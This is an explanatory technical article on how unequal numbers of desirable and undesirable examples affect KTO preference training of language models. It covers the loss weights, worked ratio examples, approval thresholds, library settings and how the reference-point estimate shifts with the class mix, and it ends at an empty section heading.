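# Unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples in KTO training

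## KTO and the meaning of class imbalance

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a language model on single responses, each labelled desirable or undesirable. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) proposed it as an alternative to methods that learn from comparisons between two responses. The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. One label often outnumbers the other, sometimes by ten or fifteen to one, which is called class imbalance. In KTO, this imbalance changes how hard training pushes the model towards desirable responses relative to how hard it pushes away from undesirable ones.

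### From pairs to single labels

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. After pretraining a model on a large body of text, developers usually continue with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses to instructions. They keep a frozen copy of the resulting model, called the reference model, to measure how much the model changes in later training.

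Later training draws on judgements of quality, and these have traditionally taken the form of preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a record of which one a judge preferred. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the subject of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains on such pairs without a separate model to score them. Write r, the implied reward, for the logarithm of the trained model's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. It is positive when training has made the response more likely. The DPO loss for one pair is then

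−log σ(β(r_preferred − r_dispreferred))

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive setting. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, and a single coefficient multiplies both pushes. So DPO data is 1:1 by construction. A developer with one good answer and ten bad ones to the same prompt can form ten pairs, but the good answer then appears ten times. With ten bad answers and no good one, she can form no pairs at all.

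Binary feedback labels each response without comparing it to another. Each record consists of a prompt, a response and a true-or-false label. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation of an open-source implementation, gives the same format. Desirable and undesirable examples are not paired, so the class ratio (desirable examples n_D to undesirable examples n_U, by number) can take any value. *DSTC* (2024), a paper on training code models with tests that the models write themselves, cites this as a difference between KTO and DPO.

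Developers can still use preference pairs with KTO. The Hugging Face trainer splits each pair into one desirable and one undesirable example, so n pairs become 2n examples at a ratio of exactly 1:1. Ethayarajh and colleagues did the same in most of their experiments. They called the assumption behind it naive, which is fair because the worse of two good answers gets labeled "undesirable". The even ratio comes from the pair format and does not reflect how many good and bad responses the model produces.

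### The loss and its gradient

In the compact form that *SLIME* (2026), a paper on a related training loss, gives for KTO, the loss of one example is

λ_D · (1 − σ(β(r − z0))) for a desirable response

λ_U · σ(β(r − z0)) for an undesirable response

and training minimises the average over the data.

KTO compares each response's implied reward with a reference point, z0. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained model from the reference model, which amounts to the average implied reward of the trained model's own responses. In practice, the trainer estimates z0 from mismatched prompts and responses in the same batch. A desirable example reduces the loss only if its reward rises relative to z0. If the model raises that reward by drifting away from the reference model in general, z0 rises too and the gain disappears.

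β sets how quickly the loss flattens as r moves away from z0, and Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 0.1 for most cases. The loss weights λ_D and λ_U multiply the loss of each desirable and each undesirable example. They descend from the loss-aversion coefficient of prospect theory, for which Tversky and Kahneman found a median of 2.25 in experiments with monetary gambles: a loss weighed a little more than twice as much as an equal gain. In KTO the same two numbers also serve to offset unequal class sizes, by raising the weight of the rarer class until the weighted counts are roughly level. Both default to 1, in the paper and in the Hugging Face trainer, so a developer who leaves them alone has made no correction.

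How much a single example moves the model depends on the gradient of its loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues derive this in the proof of their Proposition 4.1. With z = r − z0, and with z0 treated as a constant, the gradient has the size

λ · β · σ(βz) · (1 − σ(βz)) · ‖∇ log π(y|x)‖

where π(y|x) is the trained model's probability for response y to prompt x, and λ is the weight of the example's class. For a desirable example the update pushes log π up, for an undesirable one down.

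The factor σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)) peaks at 0.25 when βz = 0. It falls to 0.105 at βz = 2 and to 0.0066, about one thirty-eighth of the maximum, at βz = 5. The values at −2 and −5 are the same as those at 2 and 5. This shrinking of the gradient far from the reference point is called saturation. With β = 0.1, βz = 5 requires z = 50, which a long response can reach because its log-probability is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments in which the model writes. If z0 is near zero, a 200-token response reaches z = 50 when the log-probability of each token is 0.25 higher on average than under the reference model, which makes each token about 28% more likely.

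Saturation is harmless for a desirable example at βz = 5, because the model has already learned it. At βz = −5, the gradient coefficient is just as small, even though the model rates the response far below the baseline. DPO's coefficient, by contrast, is largest for the pairs that the model orders most wrongly. Ethayarajh and colleagues see KTO's behaviour as an advantage when labels are noisy, because a "desirable" response that the model finds very unlikely may have the wrong label. They also concede that KTO may ignore examples that are hard to learn but necessary, and they suggest a lower β and more passes through the data as a remedy. Ignoring such examples presumably does more harm in a rare class, where few other examples teach the same thing.

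### Each class's share of the pull

At the first training step the trained model and the reference model are identical. Every implied reward is zero, z0 is zero, and every example has z = 0. All examples therefore sit at the maximum of the curve, and each contributes a gradient of size λβ/4 times the size of its log-probability gradient. Adding these sizes over the whole dataset, and cancelling what both classes have in common, gives the desirable examples' share of the total pull:

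λ_D n_D / (λ_D n_D + λ_U n_U)

With equal weights, this share is 1/11 (about 9%) at a class ratio of 1:10, 25% at 1:3, and about 6% at 1:15. It depends on the counts and weights only through the effective ratio, λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U), and equals one half when that ratio is 1.

The calculation assumes that log-probability gradients are of similar size in the two classes, which may well be false. Longer responses sum over more tokens, and tokens to which the model assigns low probability tend to produce larger gradients. If the undesirable responses had gradients twice as large on average, the desirable share at 1:10 would fall below 5%. The calculation also adds up gradient sizes and ignores their directions, although gradients from different examples partly cancel (two responses to one prompt may share most of their wording). It is therefore a rough measure of influence, useful mainly because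 it requires only the counts and the weights.

A desirable example raises the probability of a particular response, while an undesirable example lowers the probability of one without specifying what should replace it. Because the model's probabilities must sum to 1, the probability of other responses must rise, but the example doesn't determine which ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect that a model that has already learned the good responses in supervised fine-tuning will tend to scatter the probability it removes from bad ones. At a 1:10 ratio of desirable to undesirable examples with equal weights, about 91% of the initial pull comes from undesirable examples.

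That balance holds only at the start of training. Suppose the ratio is 1:10 with equal weights, and training has pushed the undesirable examples to βz = −2 while the desirable ones remain at 0. The desirable examples' share of the gradient rises from 9% to 19%. If the undesirable examples reach −5, that share is 79%, though the total gradient is now small. These values are invented, and in a real run both classes move at once, but they show why the class ratio alone does not determine how much each class influences the finished model.

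### Where the unequal numbers come from

Users may give much more negative feedback than positive. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) used a language model to search one million real conversations with chat models for remarks such as "thank you" or "that's wrong". They found 173,859 pieces of feedback, with about 15 negative ones for each positive. This did not surprise them, because correcting a model may get the user a better answer, while thanking it gets the user very little. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat tool for software developers, about 7% of turns expressed negative sentiment and about 1% positive.

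Rating buttons do not always produce such a skew. In the public deployment described in *BlenderBot 3* (2022), people could rate each chatbot turn with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They liked 3.4% of the smaller model's turns and 4.0% of the larger one's, and disliked about 3% of either, so the ratio of likes to dislikes was close to 1:1.

The figure of 15 to one is also less reliable than it looks. In conversations that one of the researchers had annotated by hand, only 58 of the 134 passages the automatic method picked out were correct, though it never confused positive with negative. The ratio also depends on what counts as negative. The hand annotation contained 9 positive cases and 92 negative ones, or about 1:10, but in 61 of the negative cases users were rephrasing a request or asking for clarification. With only the 31 cases in which a user told the model it was wrong, the ratio is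 about 1:3.

Automatic grading is another source of skew. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) applies KTO to labels that come from running code. With these labels, the pass rate determines the ratio of desirable to undesirable examples. A model that solves one problem in eleven yields 1:10, and a stronger model on the same problems might yield 10:1. Numerical scores can be converted to labels by choosing a threshold and calling everything above it desirable, which Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest as the simplest way to use ratings in KTO. Moving the threshold changes the ratio even when the responses stay the same.

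Experimenters also create imbalance on purpose. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether KTO's results depended on its examples coming from preference pairs. They randomly discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples and kept all the undesirable ones, which changed the ratio of desirable to undesirable examples from 1:1 to 1:10 and left most undesirable examples without their preferred counterpart. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) removed some examples from each class in turn while training a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text in parallel instead of writing it from left to right.

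Randomly discarding examples from a class makes it smaller, but the remaining examples still resemble the original set. A class that is small because users or graders rarely give that label may not be representative. The responses that pass a strict grader probably come mostly from easy problems, and users who say thank you may differ from those who don't. An experiment that discards data at random isolates the effect of unequal numbers, but a developer whose 1:10 ratio comes from real users also has a selection problem, which no choice of loss weights addresses.

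### A skewed ratio and a shortage

A ratio of 1:10 can mean 100,000 desirable examples and a million undesirable ones, or 100 and 1,000. In both cases, the desirable examples initially account for 9% of the pull on the model, and setting λ_D = 10 and λ_U = 1 raises that share to one half. The datasets are still very different, because the smaller one has only 100 desirable examples to learn from.

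Multiplying an example's loss by ten has much the same effect as putting ten copies of it into the data. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) shows that for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, re-weighting the loss gives nearly the same estimate as randomly resampling the existing minority examples. The argument carries over to KTO's summed loss as long as z0 stays fixed. A hundred responses with a weight of ten still cover the same few prompts, and the weight amplifies their quirks of wording and labelling errors. When crowdworkers reviewed ratings from the *BlenderBot 3* deployment, they disagreed with 30% of the users' likes. Scattered errors at that rate would tend to average out among 100,000 likes, but among 100, a few odd ones could strongly influence the model.

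A large dataset also makes it possible to reduce the imbalance by discarding examples from the larger class. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had 8,448 positive examples, at a ratio of roughly 1:15 to negatives. They kept only the negatives in which users told the model it was wrong, then down-sampled those before running KTO. On a model already fine-tuned on the positive examples, this produced a small gain of one to three percentage points in win rate against the original pretrained model. Their hand-annotated conversations had a milder ratio, about 1:10, but were so few that the same procedure would have left only nine examples of each class.

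Experiments that discard examples tend to blur this distinction. Removing 90% of the desirable examples cuts both their number and their ratio to undesirable examples by a factor of ten, so a drop in quality could come from either change. Jindal and colleagues found that their model benefited more from additional desirable examples than from additional undesirable ones, but each step in their comparison changed both a count and the ratio. Separating the two effects would require further runs, some that vary only the number of undesirable examples and others that shrink both classes by the same proportion.

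## How the loss weights offset unequal numbers

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the loss weights so that the effective ratio lies between 1 and 3/2:

1 ≤ λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) ≤ 3/2

At the first training step, the lower limit gives the two classes equal influence on the model, and the upper limit gives desirable examples 60% of the total influence. The rule therefore allows desirable examples to have somewhat more influence than undesirable ones, but not less.

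In the first version of the paper, from February 2024, the upper limit on the effective ratio was 4/3. This explains why the researchers set λ_D to 13.33 after discarding 90% of the desirable examples. At a class ratio of 1:10, that weight gives an effective ratio of 4/3. The current rule would allow a λ_D of up to 15.

### Worked examples at 1:10 and 10:1

With 1,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples and λ_U left at 1, the effective ratio is λ_D × 1,000 / 10,000, or λ_D / 10. To keep this ratio between 1 and 1.5, λ_D must be between 10 and 15. If the numbers of examples are reversed, it is simplest to leave λ_D at 1 and adjust λ_U. The effective ratio is then 10 / λ_U, so λ_U must be between 6.67 and 10.

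| Class ratio | λ_D | λ_U | Effective ratio | Desirable share of initial pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:10 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 1:10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1:10 | 13.33 | 1 | 1.33 | 57% |
| 1:10 | 15 | 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10:1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 10:1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 50% |
| 10:1 | 1 | 7.5 | 1.33 | 57% |
| 10:1 | 1 | 6.67 | 1.5 | 60% |

When desirable examples are rare, their weight must fully offset their smaller number and may go further, whereas the weight on rare undesirable examples can at most offset theirs. A developer who assumed the rule was symmetric might give 1,000 undesirable examples a weight of 15 and 10,000 desirable ones a weight of 1. The effective ratio would then be 0.67, well outside the interval.

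Only the quotient λ_D / λ_U affects the balance between the classes, so λ_D = 10 with λ_U = 1 gives the same effective ratio as λ_D = 1 with λ_U = 0.1. But the first pair makes the whole loss ten times larger, which under plain gradient descent would be equivalent to raising the learning rate tenfold. AdamW, the default optimiser in Hugging Face's trainer, cancels most of this difference by dividing each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Some difference may remain, because the trainer also shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds 1, and a larger loss produces such gradients more often. The first version of the KTO paper advised keeping one or both weights at 1, which at least makes runs easier to compare.

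The rule depends only on the number of examples in each class, not on the size of their gradients. A developer who suspects that one class has much larger gradients could measure the average gradient size for both classes on a few hundred examples before choosing weights.

### The evidence for the interval

The interval is an empirical finding, and the best value differed between experiments. In an appendix, Ethayarajh and colleagues describe making unbalanced subsets of three preference datasets: SHP, which comes from Reddit discussions; Anthropic's HH dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness; and OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations. An effective ratio of 4:3 worked best on these, whichever class was in the minority. On UltraFeedback, where a language model rated the responses, 1:1 worked best.

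The extra third stayed with the desirable examples whichever class was in the minority. If it were a further compensation for rarity, it should have switched to the undesirable examples when they became the rare ones. It therefore seems to reflect the value of the two labels on those datasets. One possible reason is that naive labelling of preference pairs marks decent answers as undesirable when they lose a comparison, and extra weight on the desirable class reduces the penalty on those answers. But UltraFeedback also consists of comparisons between responses, and the extra weight did not help there.

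The appendix reports which ratio performed best but not how the others scored, so it does not show how much worse another ratio would perform. A sweep on balanced UltraFeedback data gives some idea. The researchers varied λ_D and kept the class ratio at 1:1, so λ_D equals the effective ratio when λ_U is 1. They measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

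| λ_D | Desirable share of initial pull | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 43% | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 57% | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 67% | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Equal weights gave the best result on both benchmarks. A weight of 1.33 lowered the BBH score by 7.2 points even though it is inside the recommended interval, while a weight of 0.75, which is outside it, lowered the score by only 2.0 points. The two weights gave the same GSM8K score. Settings inside the recommended interval are therefore not uniformly good, at least on this dataset.

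The scores at λ_D = 1 match those of the paper's main UltraFeedback run, which started from Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned model with about seven billion parameters. Before KTO training, that model scored 39.0 on GSM8K and 46.3 on BBH. Every weight in the sweep raised the GSM8K score, but only 0.75 and 1 raised the BBH score. At 0.5, the BBH score fell by almost 16 points, so training with the wrong weight can be worse than skipping KTO.

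Some of these differences may be noise. The GSM8K scores all fall on half points, which suggests a test on 200 problems. If so, the gap between 53.5 and 52.0 is three problems, and the standard error of each score is about 3.5 points. The drop on BBH is less likely to be due to chance, but with one score per setting it is hard to tell how much two runs with identical weights would differ. The sweep also provides little evidence about conversation, since both benchmarks consist of problems with a correct answer.

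These experiments don't test the part of the interval between 4/3 and 3/2. The best settings in the appendix were 1:1 and 4:3, and the sweep jumps from 1.33 to 2. For a developer who can do only one run, an effective ratio of 1 looks like the safer starting point. It gave the best results on UltraFeedback in both the unbalanced experiments and the balanced sweep, and it is only a third away from the best value on the other three datasets. If she can do more runs, she could compare 0.75, 1 and 1.33 on her own evaluation.

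### One pair of numbers with two jobs

The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for unequal counts, and they also express how much worse it is to give a bad answer than to miss a good one. Rearranging the definition of the effective ratio, here written R, separates the two:

λ_D / λ_U = (n_U / n_D) × R

The factor n_U / n_D depends only on the data, while R is a value judgment, with R = 1 treating the two classes as equally important. R below 1 gives undesirable examples more than an equal share of the weight, which is loss-averse in the sense of prospect theory. The KTO paper's interval of 1 to 4/3 tends towards greater sensitivity to gains than to losses, as noted in its first version. Tversky and Kahneman's median loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 would correspond to R = 0.44, slightly below the worst setting in the UltraFeedback sweep.

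Ethayarajh and colleagues make an exception for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters more than producing especially good ones. In the first version of their paper, they suggested raising λ_U above 1 for these tasks. This is sound advice for balanced data, but on unbalanced data the effect of a given λ_U depends on the ratio of desirable to undesirable examples. If a developer wants undesirable examples to have twice the total weight of desirable ones, she needs R = 0.5. At a class ratio of 1:1, she can set λ_U = 2 and λ_D = 1. At 10:1, she needs λ_U = 20 with λ_D = 1. At 1:10, she should leave λ_U at 1 and raise λ_D to 5, because the default weights give R = 0.1, which means undesirable examples already have ten times the total weight of desirable ones.

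A weight's purpose is therefore unclear without the class ratio. λ_D = 5 could be an exact correction for a ratio of 1:5 or a deliberately cautious setting for 1:10. A weight's effect also changes with the data. Suppose a team trains on automatically graded code at a class ratio of 1:10 with λ_D = 10, then collects new responses from the improved model at a ratio of 1:3. If the team keeps the old weight, the effective ratio becomes 3.33 and desirable examples supply 77% of the initial pull. Recording R and recomputing the weights for each new dataset avoids this problem.

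Developers may also tune the weights for reasons unrelated to class counts. In their UltraFeedback experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues set λ_D to 1.75 for a variant of KTO with no reference model, although the data was balanced.

### How the weights treat responses with mixed labels

People disagree, so the same response may be labeled both desirable and undesirable. The weights then determine how much approval a response needs before KTO makes it more likely. The following threshold is derived from the loss, and none of the experiments above tested it.

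Suppose that a share q of the labels on a response are desirable and the rest undesirable. Write s for σ(β(r − z0)), which rises as the response becomes more likely, and hold z0 fixed. The average loss per label is

q λ_D (1 − s) + (1 − q) λ_U s

which rearranges to

q λ_D − [q λ_D − (1 − q) λ_U] s

If the bracket is positive, training reduces the loss by raising s, and so by making the response more likely. If the bracket is negative, training makes the response less likely. The bracket is positive when

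q > λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U)

With equal weights, the right-hand side is one half, so KTO makes a response more likely only if most people like it. With λ_D = 10 and λ_U = 1, this threshold falls to 1/11, or 9%. If one person in eight likes a response and the other seven dislike it, KTO makes it less likely under equal weights but more likely under these. Raising λ_D to 15 lowers the threshold to 6%. With λ_D = 1 and λ_U = 10, a response needs more than 91% approval to become more likely.

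Ethayarajh and colleagues have an expression of the same form in their proof of Theorem 4.3, where they then set the two weights equal. The threshold holds throughout training, unlike the shares of pull in the tables above. A response has the same implied reward whether it is labeled desirable or undesirable, so saturation shrinks the upward and downward pushes by the same factor and cannot change which is larger.

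The KTO loss is a straight line in s, so with z0 fixed it keeps pushing a response in one direction until the gradient fades. This saturation does not make the model settle at a compromise either. For DPO, the same proof shows that if a share p of judges prefer response A to response B, the loss is lowest when σ applied to β times the difference between the two responses' implied rewards equals p. The DPO optimum therefore depends on the size of the majority, whereas the direction of KTO's push depends only on which side of the threshold the approval rate falls.

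Few datasets contain the same response many times, so the threshold matters more for groups of similar responses whose probabilities tend to rise or fall together during training, such as brief answers to medical questions. The calculation is only approximate for these groups because their members differ in wording and implied reward. It also includes only the direct effect of the group's own labels, but training on other examples changes the same parameters and may also change the probabilities of these responses.

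The responses to a prompt cannot all become more likely, even if they all exceed the threshold. Theorem 4.3 covers a prompt with two possible responses, A and B, where most judges prefer A. With equal weights, KTO raises the probability of A relative to B. That guarantee can fail when the weights differ. If 70% of judges prefer A and each comparison is split into one desirable and one undesirable label, then 70% of A's labels and 30% of B's are desirable. With λ_D = 10 and λ_U = 1, both shares exceed the 9% threshold. The net upward push has a coefficient of 6.7 for A (10 × 0.7 − 0.3) and 2.3 for B (10 × 0.3 − 0.7).

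A gets the stronger push, but a response that already has most of the probability has little room to rise. The same steps as in the proof show that the first update favours A only if the model starts by giving A less than about 2.9 times the probability of B. If A starts at 80% and B at 20%, the update moves probability towards B, the answer that most judges liked less. Split pairs are balanced overall, so the rule would not give λ_D = 10 for a dataset made up entirely of them. But the same thing could happen to a prompt with unusually popular answers in a dataset whose overall ratio is 1:10.

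### When a lower threshold is appropriate

Setting the effective ratio to exactly 1 has a simple consequence. Since λ_D / λ_U then equals n_U / n_D, the threshold becomes

n_D / (n_D + n_U)

which is the share of desirable labels in the whole dataset. Equal weights ask whether most people approve of a response. Weights that balance the classes ask whether it does better than the average response in the data. Which question is the right one depends on why desirable labels are rare.

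If desirable labels were discarded at random, the lower threshold is correct. Suppose a response originally had 100 desirable and 100 undesirable labels. After 90% of the desirable labels are removed, about 10 remain, or 9% of the new total. With λ_D = 10, the response is exactly at the threshold, as it was under equal weights before the removal. In general, if a fraction k of the desirable labels is kept, multiplying their weight by 1/k restores the original threshold. With λ_D = 13.33 or 15, the threshold corresponds to 43% or 40% approval in the original data, a modest lean toward desirable labels that the recommended interval allows. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested large weights in this situation, since they created the imbalance themselves.

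When feedback comes from users, the class ratio may partly reflect which users choose to respond. Don-Yehiya and colleagues explained the excess of negative feedback in their data this way. If dissatisfied users are five times as likely to leave feedback as satisfied ones, the missing positive feedback has much the same effect as removing desirable examples at random. A recorded ratio of 1:15 desirable to undesirable examples would then correspond to a true ratio of 1:3. Setting λ_D = 5 restores a 50% threshold among all users, whereas the balancing weight of 15 lowers it to 25%. The right correction depends on the two response rates, which can't be determined from the counts alone. A developer could estimate them by asking a random sample of users for ratings and comparing those with the volunteered ones, provided that most of the sample answers.

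Users may also actually dislike most of the answers. If so, setting λ_D = 10 at a ratio of 1:10 makes KTO promote responses that 85% of people reject, as long as people reject the average response even more often. This may still be reasonable for a weak model that can't produce anything better, because equal weights would push down almost all of its responses, including the best ones. Rewarding responses that beat the average at least moves the model toward its better ones. That may be good enough if the model is meant to improve gradually over several rounds of feedback.

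This standard is a poor one when the label expresses a minimum requirement. A response that 15% of raters find acceptable and 85% find abusive should not become more likely because other responses are worse. In such cases a developer may want a threshold above one half. With λ_U = 9 and λ_D = 1, a response needs more than 90% approval, so a minority of one in ten can block it. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that KTO with equal weights resolves disagreement in favour of the majority, which they say conflicts with many theories of fairness. Unequal weights change the size of the majority that a response needs, but the change is the same for every prompt and every group of raters.

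Using the same threshold for every prompt is a problem for ordinary quality ratings as well. If users approve of 60% of answers to easy questions and 2% of answers to hard ones, and the overall ratio of desirable to undesirable examples is 1:10, balancing the classes sets the threshold at 9% approval for both kinds of question. Training then makes an easy-question answer with 30% approval more likely, though it is among the worse answers to its prompt, and makes a hard-question answer with 5% approval less likely, though it is among the best available. No single pair of weights can fix this. A developer would have to choose weights separately for each kind of prompt, or compare responses within a prompt.

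Labels from an automatic grader are simpler to handle because a fixed set of tests gives the same program the same label every time. This makes q either 0 or 1, so training with any positive weights raises the probability of a passing program and lowers that of a failing one. The weights still affect the relative strength of these two effects, and the threshold still applies to groups of similar programs where some pass and some fail. Because the grader labels every response it runs, the ratio of desirable to undesirable examples has no reporting bias to correct.

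The loss weights change how many wrong labels it takes to push responses in the wrong direction. With equal weights, training makes a group of bad responses more likely only if more than half of its labels are mistaken. With λ_D = 10 and λ_U = 1, this happens once more than 9% are mistaken, while a group of good responses becomes less likely only if more than 91% of its labels are mistaken dislikes. Checking likes by hand is therefore worthwhile when they are rare and carry a large weight, and their small number makes this practical.

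### Settings in training libraries

In TRL, Hugging Face's post-training library, which includes a KTO trainer, λ_D is called `desirable_weight` and λ_U `undesirable_weight`. Both default to 1.0. In the current documentation, Hugging Face tells users to raise the weight of the less common class until the effective ratio is between 1:1 and 4:3, the interval from the first version of the KTO paper. Hugging Face explains the weights as reflecting human loss aversion in its description of the method and as countering unequal numbers in its list of settings, without separating the two purposes.

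Users have to adjust the weights for unequal counts themselves. In the August 2025 source code, Hugging Face's trainer counted both classes before training and printed a warning if neither weight fell within a suggested range. For 1,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples with default weights, the suggested change would be a `desirable_weight` between 10 and 13.3 or an `undesirable_weight` between 0.08 and 0.1, but not both. Training would then continue with both weights still at 1. Hugging Face has since refactored the trainer, so current releases may not include this check.

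The warning never appears when the two counts are equal, whatever the weights, so it would not have flagged λ_D = 0.5 in the UltraFeedback sweep. At a ratio of 1:10, it appears for λ_D = 15, which is acceptable under the current version of the paper. The suggested weights are also rounded to two decimal places. At a ratio of 1:200, the suggested range for `undesirable_weight` is 0 to 0.01, and choosing 0.01 would give an effective ratio of 0.5. When undesirable examples greatly outnumber desirable ones, adjusting `desirable_weight` is safer.

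The team behind KTO has its own library, *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)*. According to the README in co-author Niklas Muennighoff's copy, the KTO settings are in a configuration file, and users can override them on the command line, as the README does with β in its example. The README has no advice on unequal class sizes and no step for deriving weights from the counts. It also includes an example of writing a custom loss, which uses a simplified version of KTO without class weights, so anyone who builds on that example must add them before training on unbalanced data.

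Ludwig, an open-source framework for training models from configuration files, uses the same two names as TRL. Its KTO example sets `desirable_weight` to 1.0.

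## How the reference point moves with the class mix

At the first training step, the loss weights alone set the balance between the classes. After that, an example's effect on the update also depends on its distance from the reference point z0. KTO estimates z0 from the training responses, so the estimate depends on how many of them are desirable. Weights computed from the class counts don't adjust for this.

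### Estimating z0 from mismatched pairs

Computing z0 exactly would require generating new responses throughout training, which Ethayarajh and colleagues consider too slow. They use a cheaper estimate for each microbatch, the group of examples that a device processes together:

1. Pair each prompt with the response to another prompt. Prompt 1 gets response 2, prompt 2 gets response 3, and so on, until the last prompt gets response 1.
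2. For each mismatched pair, compute the log-ratio that defines the implied reward.
3. Average these log-ratios.
4. If the average is negative, replace it with zero.

All examples in the microbatch, desirable or undesirable, then share this z0. The last step, called clamping, is used because the true z0 is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative. Clamping biases the estimate upwards but reduces its variance.

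Pairing responses with the wrong prompts requires an extra pass through the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept this because people often choose feedback examples for being especially good or bad, and such examples have unusually large rewards when paired with their own prompts. Mismatching removes the part of a response's reward that comes from answering the right question, but any general habit the model has learned, such as favouring polite openings or avoiding one-line answers, still affects the estimate.

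Hugging Face's 2025 source code shifts the responses by one place within each device's batch, so each response enters the reference point estimate exactly once. If a batch has ten undesirable responses and one desirable one, the code averages over those same eleven. It then averages across devices before clamping. The trainer reads examples in their stored order, so the mix in a batch resembles the overall class ratio only if the developer has shuffled the data.

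Training does not differentiate through z0, so z0 contributes no gradient of its own. It only changes where each example falls on the saturation curve, and therefore how large that example's gradient is. It does not affect the approval threshold, which the loss weights set.

### Why the estimate can be too low

Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the estimate may be too low, because the model may learn to make undesirable responses less likely whatever prompt precedes them. Their log-ratios under mismatched prompts are then negative and pull the average down. This effect should grow with the share of undesirable responses in the batch. At a class ratio of 1:10, ten of every eleven terms in the average come from undesirable responses.

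Underestimating z0 changes the balance between the classes. Suppose desirable responses have an implied reward of +20 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) and undesirable ones −20, and the true z0 is 10. With β = 0.1, the factor σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)) in the gradient is 0.197 for desirable examples and 0.045 for undesirable ones. If the estimate is 0, both factors are 0.105, which is more than twice the correct value for undesirable examples and about half the correct value for desirable ones.

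So even a perfect estimate of z0 would not keep the two classes' pull equal. As the model moves away from the reference model, the true z0 rises, which moves successful desirable examples closer to the steep part of the curve and successful undesirable ones further from it. With z0 = 10 and weights that exactly offset the counts, desirable examples would supply 81% of the pull at any class ratio. With the estimated z0, this shift also depends on the class ratio.

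Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the estimated z0 to approach zero quickly if the reference model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the desirable examples. In that case, they say developers can set z0 to zero to save computation. They consider the estimate necessary when there was no supervised fine-tuning, or when the fine-tuning data was not part of the KTO data.

### A calculation at 1:10 and 10:1

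The following figures are calculated, not measured, with the rewards still at +20 and −20 nats and β at 0.1. The calculation assumes that responses keep these rewards in full when paired with the wrong prompt. This is a worst case, because it means that nothing the model has learned depends on the prompt.

At a desirable-to-undesirable ratio of 1:10, the average log-ratio is (20 − 200) / 11, or −16.4, which KTO clamps to zero. Desirable examples are then 20 nats above the reference point and undesirable ones 20 nats below it, so both have a gradient factor of 0.105. If the weights offset the counts (λ_D = 10, λ_U = 1), each class still contributes half of the total gradient weight.

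At 10:1, the average is +16.4, so clamping has no effect. Desirable examples are only 3.6 nats above the reference point, and their factor rises to 0.242, close to the maximum of 0.25. Undesirable examples are 36.4 nats below it, and their factor falls to 0.025. With λ_D = 1 and λ_U = 10, desirable examples supply 91% of the pull, the same share they would have had at the first step with no correction. λ_U would have to be about 97 to restore an even split at this point in training.

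The result depends heavily on how much of a response's reward survives the mismatch. At 10:1, with the same rewards and weights, it changes as follows:

| Share of reward kept under a wrong prompt | z0 | Factor, desirable | Factor, undesirable | Desirable share of pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 50% |
| 25% | 4.1 | 0.141 | 0.076 | 65% |
| 50% | 8.2 | 0.180 | 0.053 | 77% |
| 100% | 16.4 | 0.242 | 0.025 | 91% |

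A weaker pull from undesirable examples at −20 may do little harm, since the model has already learned to avoid them. It does more harm for examples the model has not yet learned to avoid. An undesirable response whose probability has not changed since the start of training has an implied reward of zero, which in the worst case is 16.4 nats below the reference point. Its factor is then 0.136 instead of 0.25, so it loses almost half of its pull before the model has made it any less likely. A desirable response whose probability has not changed loses just as much, but at 10:1 the model may learn the same thing from the many other desirable examples.

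### Why clamping treats the two directions differently

Clamping matters only when the average is negative, which is more likely when most examples are undesirable. Without clamping, the calculation at 1:10 would mirror the one at 10:1. The reference point would be −16.4, the rare desirable examples would have a factor of 0.025, and they would supply only 9% of the pull despite their tenfold weight.

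Clamping z0 at zero also limits how long training keeps pushing the larger class. Suppose that at 1:10 the undesirable responses fall further, to −60, while the desirable ones stay at +20. An unclamped average would fall to −52.7. The undesirable responses would be only 7.3 nats below that average, with a factor of 0.22, so training would continue to push them down at nearly full strength. With z0 held at zero, their factor is 0.0025 and training almost stops pushing them down. Ethayarajh and colleagues make a related point when they describe KTO, saying that a KL term that cannot be negative allows faster saturation on the side of losses.

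There is no such limit at 10:1. If desirable responses rise to +60 and undesirable ones stay at −20, z0 rises to 52.7 in the worst case, and training keeps raising the desirable responses at nearly full strength. By then, the rare undesirable examples have a factor below 0.001. A developer with few undesirable examples therefore has more reason to worry about the reference point than one with few desirable examples.

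### Evidence for and against the effect

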